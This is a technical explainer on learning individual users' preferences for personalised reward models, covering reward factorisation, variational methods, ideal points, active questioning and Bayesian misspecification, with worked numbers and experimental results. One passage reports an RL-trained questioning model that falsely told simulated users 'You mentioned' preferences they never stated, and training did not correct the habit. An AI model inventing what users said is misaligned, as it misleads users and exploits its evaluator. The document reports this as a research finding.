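MiCRo can change how much each type counts from one question to the next, but it still describes everyone with a few fixed types. Suppose a user picks the longer answer 65% of the time, which falls between BRIEF (20%) and THOROUGH (80%). An observer that knows only those two types will become increasingly certain that she is THOROUGH, and will keep overestimating how much she likes long answers. If the observer describes her by a number instead, it can infer a reward difference of 0.62 for the longer answer, less than half of THOROUGH's 1.39. A *user embedding* is a short list of such numbers that summarises one person's preferences.

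Estimating a number takes more data than identifying a type. Suppose the observer replaces the two types with a normal distribution that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.39. After the user picks the longer answer three times in a row, the observer is 92% sure that she prefers longer answers, compared with 98.5% under the two types, because many people in the new population hardly care about length. Estimating how strongly she prefers them is harder still. From n comparisons alone, the standard error of an estimated reward difference is at least 2/√n, which is 0.67 after nine comparisons and 0.28 after 50. With an error of 0.67, the observer can tell THOROUGH from BRIEF, whose rewards are 2.77 apart, but not from the user who picks the longer answer 65% of the time.

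### Shared scores and personal weights

*Reward factorisation* learns several scores from everyone's choices and leaves only a few weights to learn for each person:

r(prompt, answer) = w · φ(prompt, answer) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

A neural network computes the K scores φ, which might measure qualities such as conciseness or formality. Each person has their own weights w. PReF and LoRe, two methods from 2025, use this design.

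To see a fit with K = 2, let φ₁ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let φ₂ be 1 if the answer contains a worked example and 0 otherwise. Before any choices, the observer gives each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. PReF handles scarce data similarly, with a penalty on large weights. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the chosen answer's scores minus the rejected answer's, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the observed choice. The most probable weights then satisfy

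w = (1 − p₁)d₁ + (1 − p₂)d₂ + (1 − p₃)d₃

so a choice that the model finds surprising pulls harder on the weights.

| Comparison | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Length weight so far | Example weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long, with an example | Short, without | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | Short, with an example | Long, without | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Short, without an example | Long, without | −0.30 | 0.68 |

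After one comparison, the observer can't tell whether the user wanted the length or the example. The second comparison suggests that she wanted the example, and the third suggests that she would rather have a short answer. But after all three, the standard deviations of the two weights have only fallen from 1 to about 0.77 and 0.83, so the probability that she prefers shorter answers, other things being equal, is about 65%.

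Weights fitted this way can predict a person's choices less accurately than a single reward model used for everyone. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* tests several methods on PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users. One of them, PReF, predicts 94.4% of choices for users it was trained on, who supply 45 comparisons each, but only 81.1% for new users, who supply nine each. The single model predicts 90.5% of the new users' choices.

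The paper's own method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), tries to avoid this by using information about other users. A network turns each of the person's comparisons into a normal distribution over possible embeddings, and VRF multiplies these distributions together. If one comparison gives a distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and another gives mean 3 and variance 4, the result has mean 1.4 and variance 0.8. The mean is closer to 1 because the first estimate is more precise. VRF then measures how far the combined distribution is from each of K reference distributions, which it learned from the whole population. Each reference distribution corresponds to one score, and the closer it is, the more weight that score gets.

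The combined variance falls with every comparison, even when the comparisons contradict each other. VRF can therefore reflect disagreement between comparisons only if the network gives the individual comparisons wide distributions.

VRF also makes less confident predictions during training when the scores disagree. It replaces the usual choice probability with

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πs²/8)))

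where m and s² are the weighted mean and variance of the K score differences between the two answers. If two equally weighted scores favour answer a by 3 and by −1, then m = 1 and s² = 4, and the probability drops from 73% to 65%. On PRISM's real conversations, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points, against 8.4 for the single reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, the gap shrank in one setting but grew slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2 points, in the other.

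None of these methods can represent a person who cares about something the shared scores don't measure. If φ covers only length and examples, no choice of w describes someone who cares about tone. Because φ depends on the prompt, the methods can represent a user who wants long answers about medicine and short ones about everything else, but only if enough earlier users' choices led the network to learn a score like that. VRF also requires the weights to be positive and add up to 1, so it can represent someone who dislikes what one score rewards only if another score rewards the opposite.

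### When the reward model ignores the embedding

Variational preference learning (VPL), a method from 2024, drops the weighted sum. An *encoder* network reads a person's comparisons and produces a normal distribution over embeddings e, and the reward model takes e as an extra input alongside the prompt and the answer. Training maximises

average log P(observed choice | e) − λ × KL

KL measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, a standard normal distribution, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For one number in the embedding, a distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a KL of 0.82, while one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a KL of zero. Passing on more information therefore increases the penalty. If the reward model predicts about as well without e, the best solution is for the encoder to produce the same distribution for everyone, and the system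 becomes a single reward model again. This failure is called *posterior collapse*.

In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested VPL on UltraFeedback-P, in which each simulated user picks the answer that GPT-4 scored higher on one criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness. With four criteria, none of the embedding's dimensions varied noticeably between users at any of the three values of λ they tried, and VPL was no more accurate than the single reward model.

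Too large a penalty can't fully explain the collapse, because with two criteria the embedding collapsed at the smallest λ and survived at the middle one. Kim and Kim suggest that the reward model learns early on to ignore e because texts and noisy feedback are hard to compress, and that it can already predict fairly well from the full prompt and answer. Avoiding collapse didn't guarantee a meaningful improvement either. In one run with two criteria, 88% of the dimensions varied between users, yet VPL scored 62.4% against the single model's 62.3%.

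Their remedy came from an experiment on a simpler dataset about pets. They reversed all of a person's choices and fed them to the encoder as if they were someone else's. In a run where the embedding worked, its mean changed sign and its variance stayed the same, while in a collapsed run neither changed.

Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) trains the encoder to show this mirror-image pattern. It also passes the embedding through a *flow*, a chain of learned transformations that can turn a normal distribution into one with several peaks. The flow shifts the embedding using the information that changes sign when the choices are reversed, and stretches it using the information that stays the same. Finally, SPL reduces the embedding's influence on the reward when the embedding is vague.

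With four criteria and at most eight comparisons per person, SPL scored 61.6%, against 57.1% for the single model. The gain fell to 1.2 points when each person gave only two to four comparisons. It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from the mirror-image training, because leaving it out lowered the score by 3 points with a 3-billion-parameter language model but by only 0.1 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

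### Ideal points

A weight on length makes longer answers always better or always worse, but many people want something in between. An *ideal-point model* gives each person a position u in the same space as the options and lets reward fall with distance:

r(x) = −(x − u)²

With lengths numbered from 1 to 5, a user whose ideal is 3.2 prefers length 3 to both 1 and 5. Each choice between two lengths shows which side of their midpoint her ideal is on, provided she doesn't make a mistake. If she picks 4 over 2, her ideal is above 3. Her reward for length x, −(x − u)², expands to −x² + 2ux − u², and the last term is the same for every option. So this is reward factorisation with two scores, x² and x. Everyone has a weight of −1 on x², while the weight on x, 2u, is personal.

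With d features, some may matter more than others, and a table M of numbers can describe how much each one contributes to distance:

r(a) − r(b) = −(aᵀMa − bᵀMb) + 2(Mu) · (a − b)

M contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers and Mu contains d. With ten features, someone with a private M has 55 + 10 = 65 unknowns. If everyone shares M, and the observer has already learned it from others, a new person has ten unknowns. Ten independent comparisons with exactly known probabilities are then enough to determine them, as with any ten weights.

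Learning M takes more than ten comparisons from each person. Whatever M is, some ideal point will fit a person's first ten independent comparisons exactly, so those ten give no information about M, however many people supply them, while an eleventh does. If 55 people each make 11 comparisons, the total of 605 equals the number of unknowns, 55 shared and 550 personal. These are minimum counts, and a real observer needs many more.

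PAL, an ideal-point method for language models, further reduces how many numbers must be estimated for each person by building their position from a few shared *prototypes*. With four prototypes whose weights add up to 1, a new user has three unknowns, however many features there are. For new users on PRISM, PAL scored 0.6 points higher than the single reward model in the VRF experiments but 2.8 points lower in the *One Adapts to Any* experiments.

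### Adapting to a new user on arrival

A reward model can also be trained to adapt well when data is scarce. *One Adapts to Any* proposes meta reward modelling (MRM), which extends reward factorisation by learning a starting point w₀ for everyone's weights. For each training user, MRM takes one step from w₀ using a tenth of that person's comparisons, then measures how well the adjusted weights predict the rest. It changes w₀ and the shared scores to improve the predictions after the step, so the best w₀ may not be the one that suits the average user.

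The step itself is simple. Starting from w₀ = (0, 0), every choice has probability 0.5, so with a step size of 1 the three comparisons about length and examples move the weights to

0.5 × [(1, 1) + (−1, 1) + (−1, 0)] = (−0.5, 1.0)

This points in much the same direction as the full fit, (−0.30, 0.68). In the experiments, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1% without a learned starting point, below the 64.2% of a single model. Using two shared scores instead of one helped slightly, and adding more did not help. Human taste surely varies in more than two ways, so there was probably too little data per person to support more scores.

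MRM also gives extra weight in training to users it predicts badly, which raised accuracy for new users by about 0.4 points. Some of the badly predicted users have unusual values, but others may have chosen carelessly, and prediction error alone doesn't distinguish the two groups.

A language model can also read the user's past comparisons in its prompt, which requires no personal weights. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models use the choices by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt without changing the text. The swapped labels describe someone with the opposite taste, yet on average 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

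Their alternative, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), writes the comparisons into the network. Let k be the network's internal representation of an answer. Within a single layer, P-TTT changes the reward of a new answer by an amount proportional to

[(k of chosen 1 − k of rejected 1) + (k of chosen 2 − k of rejected 2) + …] · (k of new answer)

A new answer gains reward for resembling answers the person chose and loses it for resembling answers they rejected. With length and examples as k, the sum in brackets is (−1, 2), the same direction as MRM's step from zero. P-TTT differs mainly in weighting every comparison equally, while MRM gives less weight to choices it already predicted once w₀ is no longer zero.

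Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single block of the network, swapping the labels in a person's history exactly reverses the history's effect on the reward gap between two answers. This doesn't always reverse the prediction. If the shared model favours an answer by 0.5 and the person's history adds 0.3, swapping the labels only reduces that answer's lead from 0.8 to 0.2. In their tests, swapping the labels changed 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions.

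PLUS, a method first released in 2025, represents the person in words. One language model learns to summarise a user's comparisons, and the reward model takes the summary as input. The user could also read the summary and correct mistakes, which isn't possible with an embedding. But the summary may leave out important details, and PLUS gained little in Wang and colleagues' comparison on simulated users.

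| Method (1-billion-parameter model) | UltraFeedback-P, 2 criteria | UltraFeedback-P, 4 criteria | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| PLUS | 51.4% | 58.7% | 50.8% |
| SPL | 50.6% | 59.2% | 50.1% |
| MRM | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

These scores aren't comparable with those from other papers, even when the dataset has the same name. The single model scores about 50% on PersonalLLM here and 90.5% in the VRF experiments, so the two tests must differ greatly in how often users disagree with the majority or in how hard the pairs are.

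### Real people and simulated ones

Both PersonalLLM and UltraFeedback-P simulate their users. In the VRF experiments, each PersonalLLM user is a set of weights on the scores of ten existing reward models, and chooses whichever answer has the higher weighted total. Reward factorisation assumes that people choose by a weighted sum of shared scores, which is true of these users by construction. In the setting the paper calls very diverse, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one of the ten reward models, so the population is close to ten discrete types. UltraFeedback-P has two or four types. Neither that setting nor UltraFeedback-P tests whether a method can place someone who lies between types.

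PRISM and Reddit TL;DR contain choices by real people. PRISM's participants scored several answers in their own conversations with language models, and the experimenters turned the highest- and lowest-scored answers into comparisons. In Reddit TL;DR, annotators judged summaries of strangers' posts, so some of the differences between them may reflect how carefully they read. Only 40 annotators made enough judgements to be included, and half of those serve as new users.

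The next table gives accuracy for new users. The SPL rows use the 3-billion-parameter model, and the PersonalLLM row uses the most diverse setting.

| Method | Dataset | Users | Comparisons per new user | Single model | Personalised | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRF | PRISM | Real | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% | 1.4 |
| MRM | PRISM | Real | Half of about 6 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% | 0.7 |
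| VRF | Reddit TL;DR | Real | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% | 2.0 |
| MRM | Reddit TL;DR | Real | 50 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 1.3 |
| VRF | PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 |
| SPL | UltraFeedback-P, 2 criteria | Simulated | Up to 8 | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| SPL | UltraFeedback-P, 4 criteria | Simulated | Up to 8 | 57.1% | 61.6% | 4.5 |

With real people, the gains are between 0.7 and 2 points. On PRISM, the two papers' single models differ by 4 points, so the choice of underlying model and training may matter more than personalisation. The gains could be small even if people differ, because real choices are noisy. An observer certain that a user was THOROUGH would still predict only 80% of her picks.

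Because an average can hide users whose choices the model predicts badly, *One Adapts to Any* also reports accuracy for the lowest-scoring tenth of users. On PRISM this was 37.9% for MRM, which is worse than guessing but only weak evidence that MRM predicts some people's choices less accurately than others'. New users in VRF's version of PRISM have only about nine test comparisons each, so even if a model predicted every user's choices with 65% accuracy, luck alone would leave the lowest-scoring tenth at about 37%. Reddit TL;DR is much better suited to this question because it has over a thousand test comparisons per person.

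### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

Nearly all these results measure accuracy on *held-out comparisons*, choices by the same person that the observer hasn't seen. A high score doesn't show that the observer has recovered what the person values, because part of it comes from taste that everyone shares. In the VRF experiments on PersonalLLM, the single model was right 90.5% of the time without any information about the user, so VRF's 95.1% mostly reflects agreement between users. VRF made about half as many errors as the single model, which is more informative than its overall accuracy.

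A model can also fit a person's choices without using their preferences. When Wang and colleagues put past comparisons in the prompt, one model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 99.8% on its training data but reached only 51.9% on new data. They suggest that such models rely on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had asked before. The swapped labels support this explanation but aren't conclusive alone, because if nobody in the population prefers false answers, a model is right to keep favouring the true answer even when a user's labels mark the false one as preferred.

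An observer can predict a person's choices well on new data and still have learned the wrong value, as with the student who kept a long answer for its worked example. Suppose she picks the answer with an example 80% of the time, whatever its length, and that answer is also the longer one in 95% of the test comparisons. An observer that has learned "longer is better" predicts her choices correctly 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the time, and one that has learned her real value scores 80%. This three-point gap is only a little larger than the gains on real people in the table. The gap widens once long answers stop coming with examples. When only the short answer has an example, she picks it 80% of the time, so the first observer predicts only 20% of those choices correctly.

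A better test would use the inferred reward to choose answers and then ask the person to judge them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* runs part of this test. Each method picked one of eight answers for new PRISM users, and VRF's picks had the highest win rate against the single model's. But GPT-5.1 judged the picks after reading each user's profile, so the result depends on how well another model can infer a person's values from a short description.

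## Choosing which questions to ask

The observer can often decide what to ask rather than only working with whatever choices come in. It can pick which two answers to show the user, or ask about a preference directly. Researchers call this *active preference elicitation*. It matters most for new users, who may answer only four or five questions before they lose patience.

### Information gain

A question is useful if the answer is likely to change what the observer believes. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. For something with two possible outcomes, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is

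H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain.

The *information gain* of a question is the expected fall in the observer's entropy about what it is trying to learn. Suppose THOROUGH and BRIEF are equally likely, so the entropy over types is 1 bit. If the user compares a longer answer with a shorter one, either pick makes one type 80% likely, which leaves 0.72 bits, so the information gain is about 0.28 bits.

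*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) uses an equivalent formula that is often easier to compute:

information gain = H(answer) − average over types of H(answer, given the type)

The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict now, and the second measures how hard it would be to predict if the observer knew the type. The next table applies the formula to the length comparison, the comparison about sources from the population example, and a new comparison about lists, on which each type is split evenly.

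| Comparison | THOROUGH picks the first | BRIEF picks the first | Entropy of the answer | Information gain about the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or shorter | 80% | 20% | 1.00 bits | 0.28 bits |
| With or without sources | 90% | 30% | 0.97 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Bullet points or a numbered list | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |

The answer about lists reveals nothing about the type, because it would be just as unpredictable if the observer knew the type. But no answer is harder to predict, so an observer who always asks the question with the most uncertain answer, a rule known as *uncertainty sampling*, can waste every question. After one choice of the longer option, the entropy of the next length answer falls to 0.90 bits, while that of the list answer stays at 1 bit. The observer then asks about lists, and keeps doing so because the answers leave both entropies unchanged.

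The list question would be worth asking if each user always preferred the same format and the observer wanted to know which. The answer would then give a full bit about format, though still nothing about THOROUGH or BRIEF. The observer therefore has to decide what it wants information about. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) measures the information gained about all the parameters of a reward model. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) has clinicians compare one pair of patient outcomes at a time, drawn from real patients to keep the cases realistic, and measures only the information gained about the quantity that a treatment decision depends on. Similarly, an assistant that never writes lists should ignore information about format.

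### Questions people can answer well

Questions that are hard because the two answers have similar rewards already score low on information gain. If the answers differ in length by a tenth as much as before, the reward difference falls from 1.39 to 0.14. Both types then choose almost at random, and the comparison yields about 0.003 bits, an eightieth of the original amount.

The formula doesn't account for the time and effort an answer takes. A comparison that yields 0.28 bits in ten seconds is a better use of time than one that yields 0.5 bits in a minute. The form of the question matters too. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that people find it difficult to state their preferences directly, and that most of the methods it reviews ask them to compare options or pick the best one instead. *Vibrotactile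 Preference Learning* (2026), which personalises vibration feedback, also asks people how confident they are in each choice. Because that confidence is unknown until they answer, the method assumes a fixed level of noise when it selects the next pair.

People also struggle to attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe someone who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and gives little attention to how close the mug gets to a person. The demonstrations leave the robot with a misleading prior about that distance, and it uses its early questions to correct the error.

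A misleading prior can make the right question look pointless. If a user picked the longer answer three times only because it was on top, the observer is 98.5% sure of THOROUGH. Another length comparison then has an expected gain of just 0.02 bits, so the observer would rather ask about almost anything else.

Merker and colleagues correct the prior before asking any questions. Their robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about features the person handled consistently, resets its beliefs about neglected features to an uninformed prior, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. It identifies neglected features by how much they vary in the demonstrations, and uses a language model to identify irrelevant ones. In the length example, resetting the prior to 50:50 would restore the gain to 0.28 bits.

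The robot also tells the person which features to focus on. Its choice rule has a separate β for each feature, set to 0 for features it doesn't mention. If the person still considers those features, the robot will attribute the choice to the wrong cause.

In simulation, the corrected prior improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. The user study is more useful evidence on explanations because the simulated people followed them perfectly.

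### When language models ask the questions

A language model can ask users what they want, but it may ask too little or misuse the answers. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on ten sets of reasoning tasks. Each simulated user cared about a few of 20 to 25 possible attributes, such as technical jargon or empathy, and the model could ask up to five questions before answering. The models asked 1.42 questions on average. In 29.0% of cases, trying to personalise the answer made it suit the user worse than a generic one.

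The score that Li and colleagues use shows how this can happen. A judge grades how well the answer matches the user's preferred level of each attribute, from 0 to 5, and the score is the average grade weighted by how much the user cares about each attribute. Suppose a patient gives plain language a weight of 0.7 and empathy a weight of 0.3. A generic answer graded 3 on both attributes gets a score of 3. If a model predicts that the patient wants empathy and medical terminology, its answer might get 5 on empathy and 1 on language, for a score of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2.

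These results come from models available by 2025, so newer ones may do better. The simulated users also gave only direct answers, so asking few questions hurts performance more than it would with a talkative person.

### Learning which preferences go together

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method for cases where a few questions, however well worded, are unlikely to reveal everything a user cares about. Each task in the experiments has 15 criteria on which users might have a preference, and a typical user cares about two to four. If a user cares about three, five random questions reach only one of them on average and miss all three 26% of the time, so the observer has to infer the preferences it didn't ask about.

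CAPE learns how to do this from complete profiles, which record what each person in a population wants on every criterion they care about. It assumes that a latent variable z accounts for the connections between criteria:

P(profile | z) = P(level on criterion 1 | z) × P(level on criterion 2 | z) × …

After each answer from a new user, CAPE updates its probabilities for z by Bayes' rule and uses them to predict every criterion it hasn't asked about. For example, a user who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions, so CAPE asks about those next. It can choose the question with the highest information gain about z or the one whose answer is most uncertain. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response.

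In one version of CAPE, z is a type from a mixture model. The main results use a simpler version, in which z is a record of which criteria the user has answered and how, and a Bayesian linear regression predicts each criterion from that record. This version has only about 12,000 parameters and beat the mixture model on every dataset.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on problems in medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense, with 50 simulated users per problem. They mainly compared it with an 8-billion-parameter language model that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning, using a score for the final answer as the reward. In the table, 0% means an answer written without any information about the user, and 100% means one written with the user's full profile.

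| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

Reinforcement learning is difficult here because a single score, given after five questions, doesn't show which of them helped. Fifteen criteria allow 360,360 different sequences of five. The trained model largely settled on fixed sequences, and on the mathematics problems its next question never depended on the user's answer. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE changed its next question 39–62% of the time, depending on the domain.

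CAPE's 12-point lead over reinforcement learning makes its questions look more valuable than they are. Using the population's average preferences, without asking any questions, already beats reinforcement learning in three of the four domains. CAPE's five questions add about 5 points over using those averages alone.

Bose and colleagues also measured separately how much the belief model and the choice of questions helped. Without the learned connections between criteria, performance stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. With those connections, five random questions closed 21% of the gap between the population average and full knowledge of the user, and five adaptive questions closed 24%. Adaptive selection therefore needed about one fewer question to reach the same performance. On the judge's five-point scale, random selection scored only 0.01 below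 the best adaptive rule in every domain, which is no more than the variation between repeated trials.

Information gain did no better than uncertainty sampling either, despite the example about lists, probably because the simulated users answer questions about their own preferences consistently. When answers contain little noise, a hard-to-predict answer reveals something about the person.

Real people are less reliable, and may not know how much they want "pattern recognition highlighting", one of the criteria, on a scale from 1 to 5. Language models generated the simulated people and their preferences, so the connections CAPE learned may also differ from those in a real population. Li and colleagues checked the benchmark's labels of which attributes matter against human judgement, but reported only 61.5% accuracy against the majority vote, where guessing would get about half right.

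A simulator can also hide a failure. In another experiment by Bose and colleagues, the model trained by reinforcement learning began its questions with "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never stated. The simulated user accepted these claims, so training didn't correct the habit.

### A language model's guess as the prior

CAPE needs complete profiles from earlier users, which a new service doesn't have. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model's general knowledge instead. The model reads a description of the task, and of the user if one is available, and estimates how the user would trade one thing against another.

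It gives these estimates in money where possible, because the weights in a logit rule have no natural units. For a Swiss train passenger, it might estimate that saving an hour is worth 30 francs. Each minute is then worth half a franc, so the weight on a minute of travel is half the weight on a franc of cost. A train that is 20 minutes faster but costs 8 francs more is therefore worth 2 francs more to the passenger overall. The method centres a normal prior on these weights and updates it with Bayes' rule as the user makes choices.

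Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven public datasets of people's choices, with 100 test users from each. The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted a user's choice without any data from that user.

| Choices about | Uninformed prior | Language-model prior | Prior fitted to other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
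| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol cars | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The language model's prior does better than the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 points. The two largest gains are on the travel datasets, where the uninformed prior does worse than chance, so they are partly due to a weak baseline. The datasets are public and some are decades old, so the language model's training data may have included discussion of their results.

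The prior helped about as much as a small survey. Judged by *log-loss*, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, it was worth between 6 and 40 surveyed people. Judged by accuracy, it was worth at most about six, except on the beer data, where it was worth about 65. On the London, beer and electric-car data, a single observed choice removed its advantage in accuracy over the uninformed prior.

Most of the benefit came from knowledge of the task rather than the person. Describing the user raised accuracy by 15 points on London trips but lowered it by 3 points on credit cards, where the description included only age, gender and income.

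The method can also be overconfident. On the Chinese car data, its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's (1.150 against 1.100), although the difference wasn't statistically significant. It failed more clearly with an older language model, Gemma-3-12B, which gave implausibly large money values. On Swiss travel, Gemma's prior still predicted about 57% of choices correctly, but its log-loss was about 1.95, against 1.09 for the uninformed prior. The model often got the direction of a preference right but greatly exaggerated its strength.

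The observer also cannot rely on the language model's stated uncertainty. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the model's stated ranges about 16-fold before learning with its prior was as fast as learning with a prior that had a fixed, broad spread. In the running example, if a language model wrongly gives a BRIEF user an 80% chance of being THOROUGH, one shorter pick brings the odds back to even. If it gives 99.9%, reaching even odds takes five shorter picks in a row.

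The observer also shouldn't leave the updating to the language model. Giving the model the user's past choices and asking it to predict the next one was never significantly more accurate than updating the explicit prior, and was up to 18 points less accurate. Arcanjo and colleagues don't use a language model to choose the questions, and leave that for future work.

### Planning a whole batch

Sometimes the observer has to choose all its questions in advance, for example when it sends overseers a questionnaire. If it picks the eight questions with the highest individual information gain, it can end up with eight versions of the same question. *Optimal experimental design* instead evaluates the batch as a whole.

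For comparisons under the logit rule, the standard tool is the *Fisher information matrix*. If dᵢ lists the differences in features between the two options in comparison i, and pᵢ is the probability of picking the first, the matrix is

F = p₁(1 − p₁)d₁d₁ᵀ + p₂(1 − p₂)d₂d₂ᵀ + …

With enough data, the diagonal of the inverse Fisher information matrix, F⁻¹, approximates the squared standard errors of the estimated weights. A comparison adds the most information when its options differ a lot and the person could still pick either one.

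Suppose the observer wants to know how much a user values length and worked examples, and can ask for eight comparisons. Before asking, it assumes the user is equally likely to pick either option in each comparison.

| Eight comparisons | Standard error of each weight |
|---|---|
| All between a long answer with an example and a short one without | Unlimited, since the two weights can't be separated |
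| Four that vary only length, four that vary only the example | 1.00 |
| Four between long with an example and short without, four between long without and short with one | 0.71 |

Varying two features at once in a balanced way gives the same precision as making twice as many comparisons that vary one feature at a time.

The result depends on the 50:50 assumption, which the observer needs because the real probabilities depend on the weights it is trying to learn. If the user values length and examples at 1.39 each, she picks a long answer with an example over a short answer without one 94% of the time, so the observer learns little from those comparisons. The balanced batch then loses most of its advantage, because its standard errors are 1.17, compared with 1.25 for the batch that varies one feature at a time.

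In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) use the same approximation for questions with K options, giving each option a probability of 1/K. They also describe an adaptive version that estimates the weights from one batch of answers and uses them to design the next batch of questions.

To compare batches, the observer also needs to reduce F to a single number. An *A-design* minimises the total squared error across all the weights. A *V-design* counts only errors that affect the predictions the observer has to make, much as the clinical method focuses on the treatment decision. A *D-design* maximises the determinant of F, which shrinks the volume of uncertainty.

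There are usually too many possible batches of questions to find the best one exactly. Schacht and colleagues instead optimise how often each kind of option should appear, then sample the questions from those frequencies. With a fixed vocabulary, this problem is concave, so an algorithm that keeps improving the frequencies approaches the global optimum.

They applied the method to image generation, where each question asks a user to choose among images made from different prompts. In one test, which involved no human users, GPT-4.1-mini simulated users with ten different tastes, such as watercolour or film noir, and chose among four images at a time. The learned weights predicted about 60% of its held-out choices, compared with 25% for guessing. With less training data, accuracy stayed near that level when the method selected the questions but fell when they were selected at random. However,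 even the smallest training set contained 60 choices per simulated user, far more than most new users would make, and the largest contained 300.

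## Testing whether the list of types includes the person

Well-chosen questions help an observer tell the hypotheses on its list apart, but they can't help if the person matches none of them. Suppose the user who wants long answers about medicine and short ones about everything else makes 100 comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer.

| Subject | Comparisons | Her longer picks | Expected from THOROUGH | Expected from BRIEF |
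|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66 | 53 | 52.8 | 13.2 |
| Everything else | 34 | 7 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 80 | 20 |

Her longer picks outnumber her shorter ones by 20, so the odds favoring THOROUGH over BRIEF reach 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion to one. A THOROUGH user would have picked about 80 longer answers, so she is a poor match for that type, but BRIEF fits even worse and the observer considers no other types. The odds are already 16 to 1 after 10 picks, if 6 are longer.

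### Where belief settles when every type is wrong

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a general result about this situation. When none of the hypotheses is true, Bayesian belief settles on the one closest to the truth in *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is

KL = sum over options of q(c) × ln[q(c) / p(c)]

Here q(c) is the real probability that the person picks option c, and p(c) is the probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise.

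Across all subjects, our user picks the longer answer 60% of the time. THOROUGH's divergence from her is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105, and BRIEF's is 0.382. Each comparison therefore adds the difference, 0.277, to the log odds on THOROUGH over BRIEF, on average. Over 100 comparisons that adds up to 27.7, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.1 trillion.

The closest type may still be a bad one to act on. If we add a third type who picks at random, its divergence is only 0.020, and after the same 100 comparisons the odds favor it over THOROUGH by about 4,700 to 1. The assistant then concludes that she doesn't care about length, although she cares a lot about it on every subject.

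If two types are equally close to the person, belief may never settle on either. For someone who picks the longer answer exactly half the time, the log odds between THOROUGH and BRIEF move up and down at random. After 100 comparisons, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the odds favor one of the two types by at least a million to one.

### Conditions for predictions to converge

Game theorists have studied the related question of when players who update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule learn to predict each other correctly. Kalai and Lehrer gave a sufficient condition in 1993, called *absolute continuity*. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) summarises it as requiring the player to give positive probability to every event that really has positive probability.

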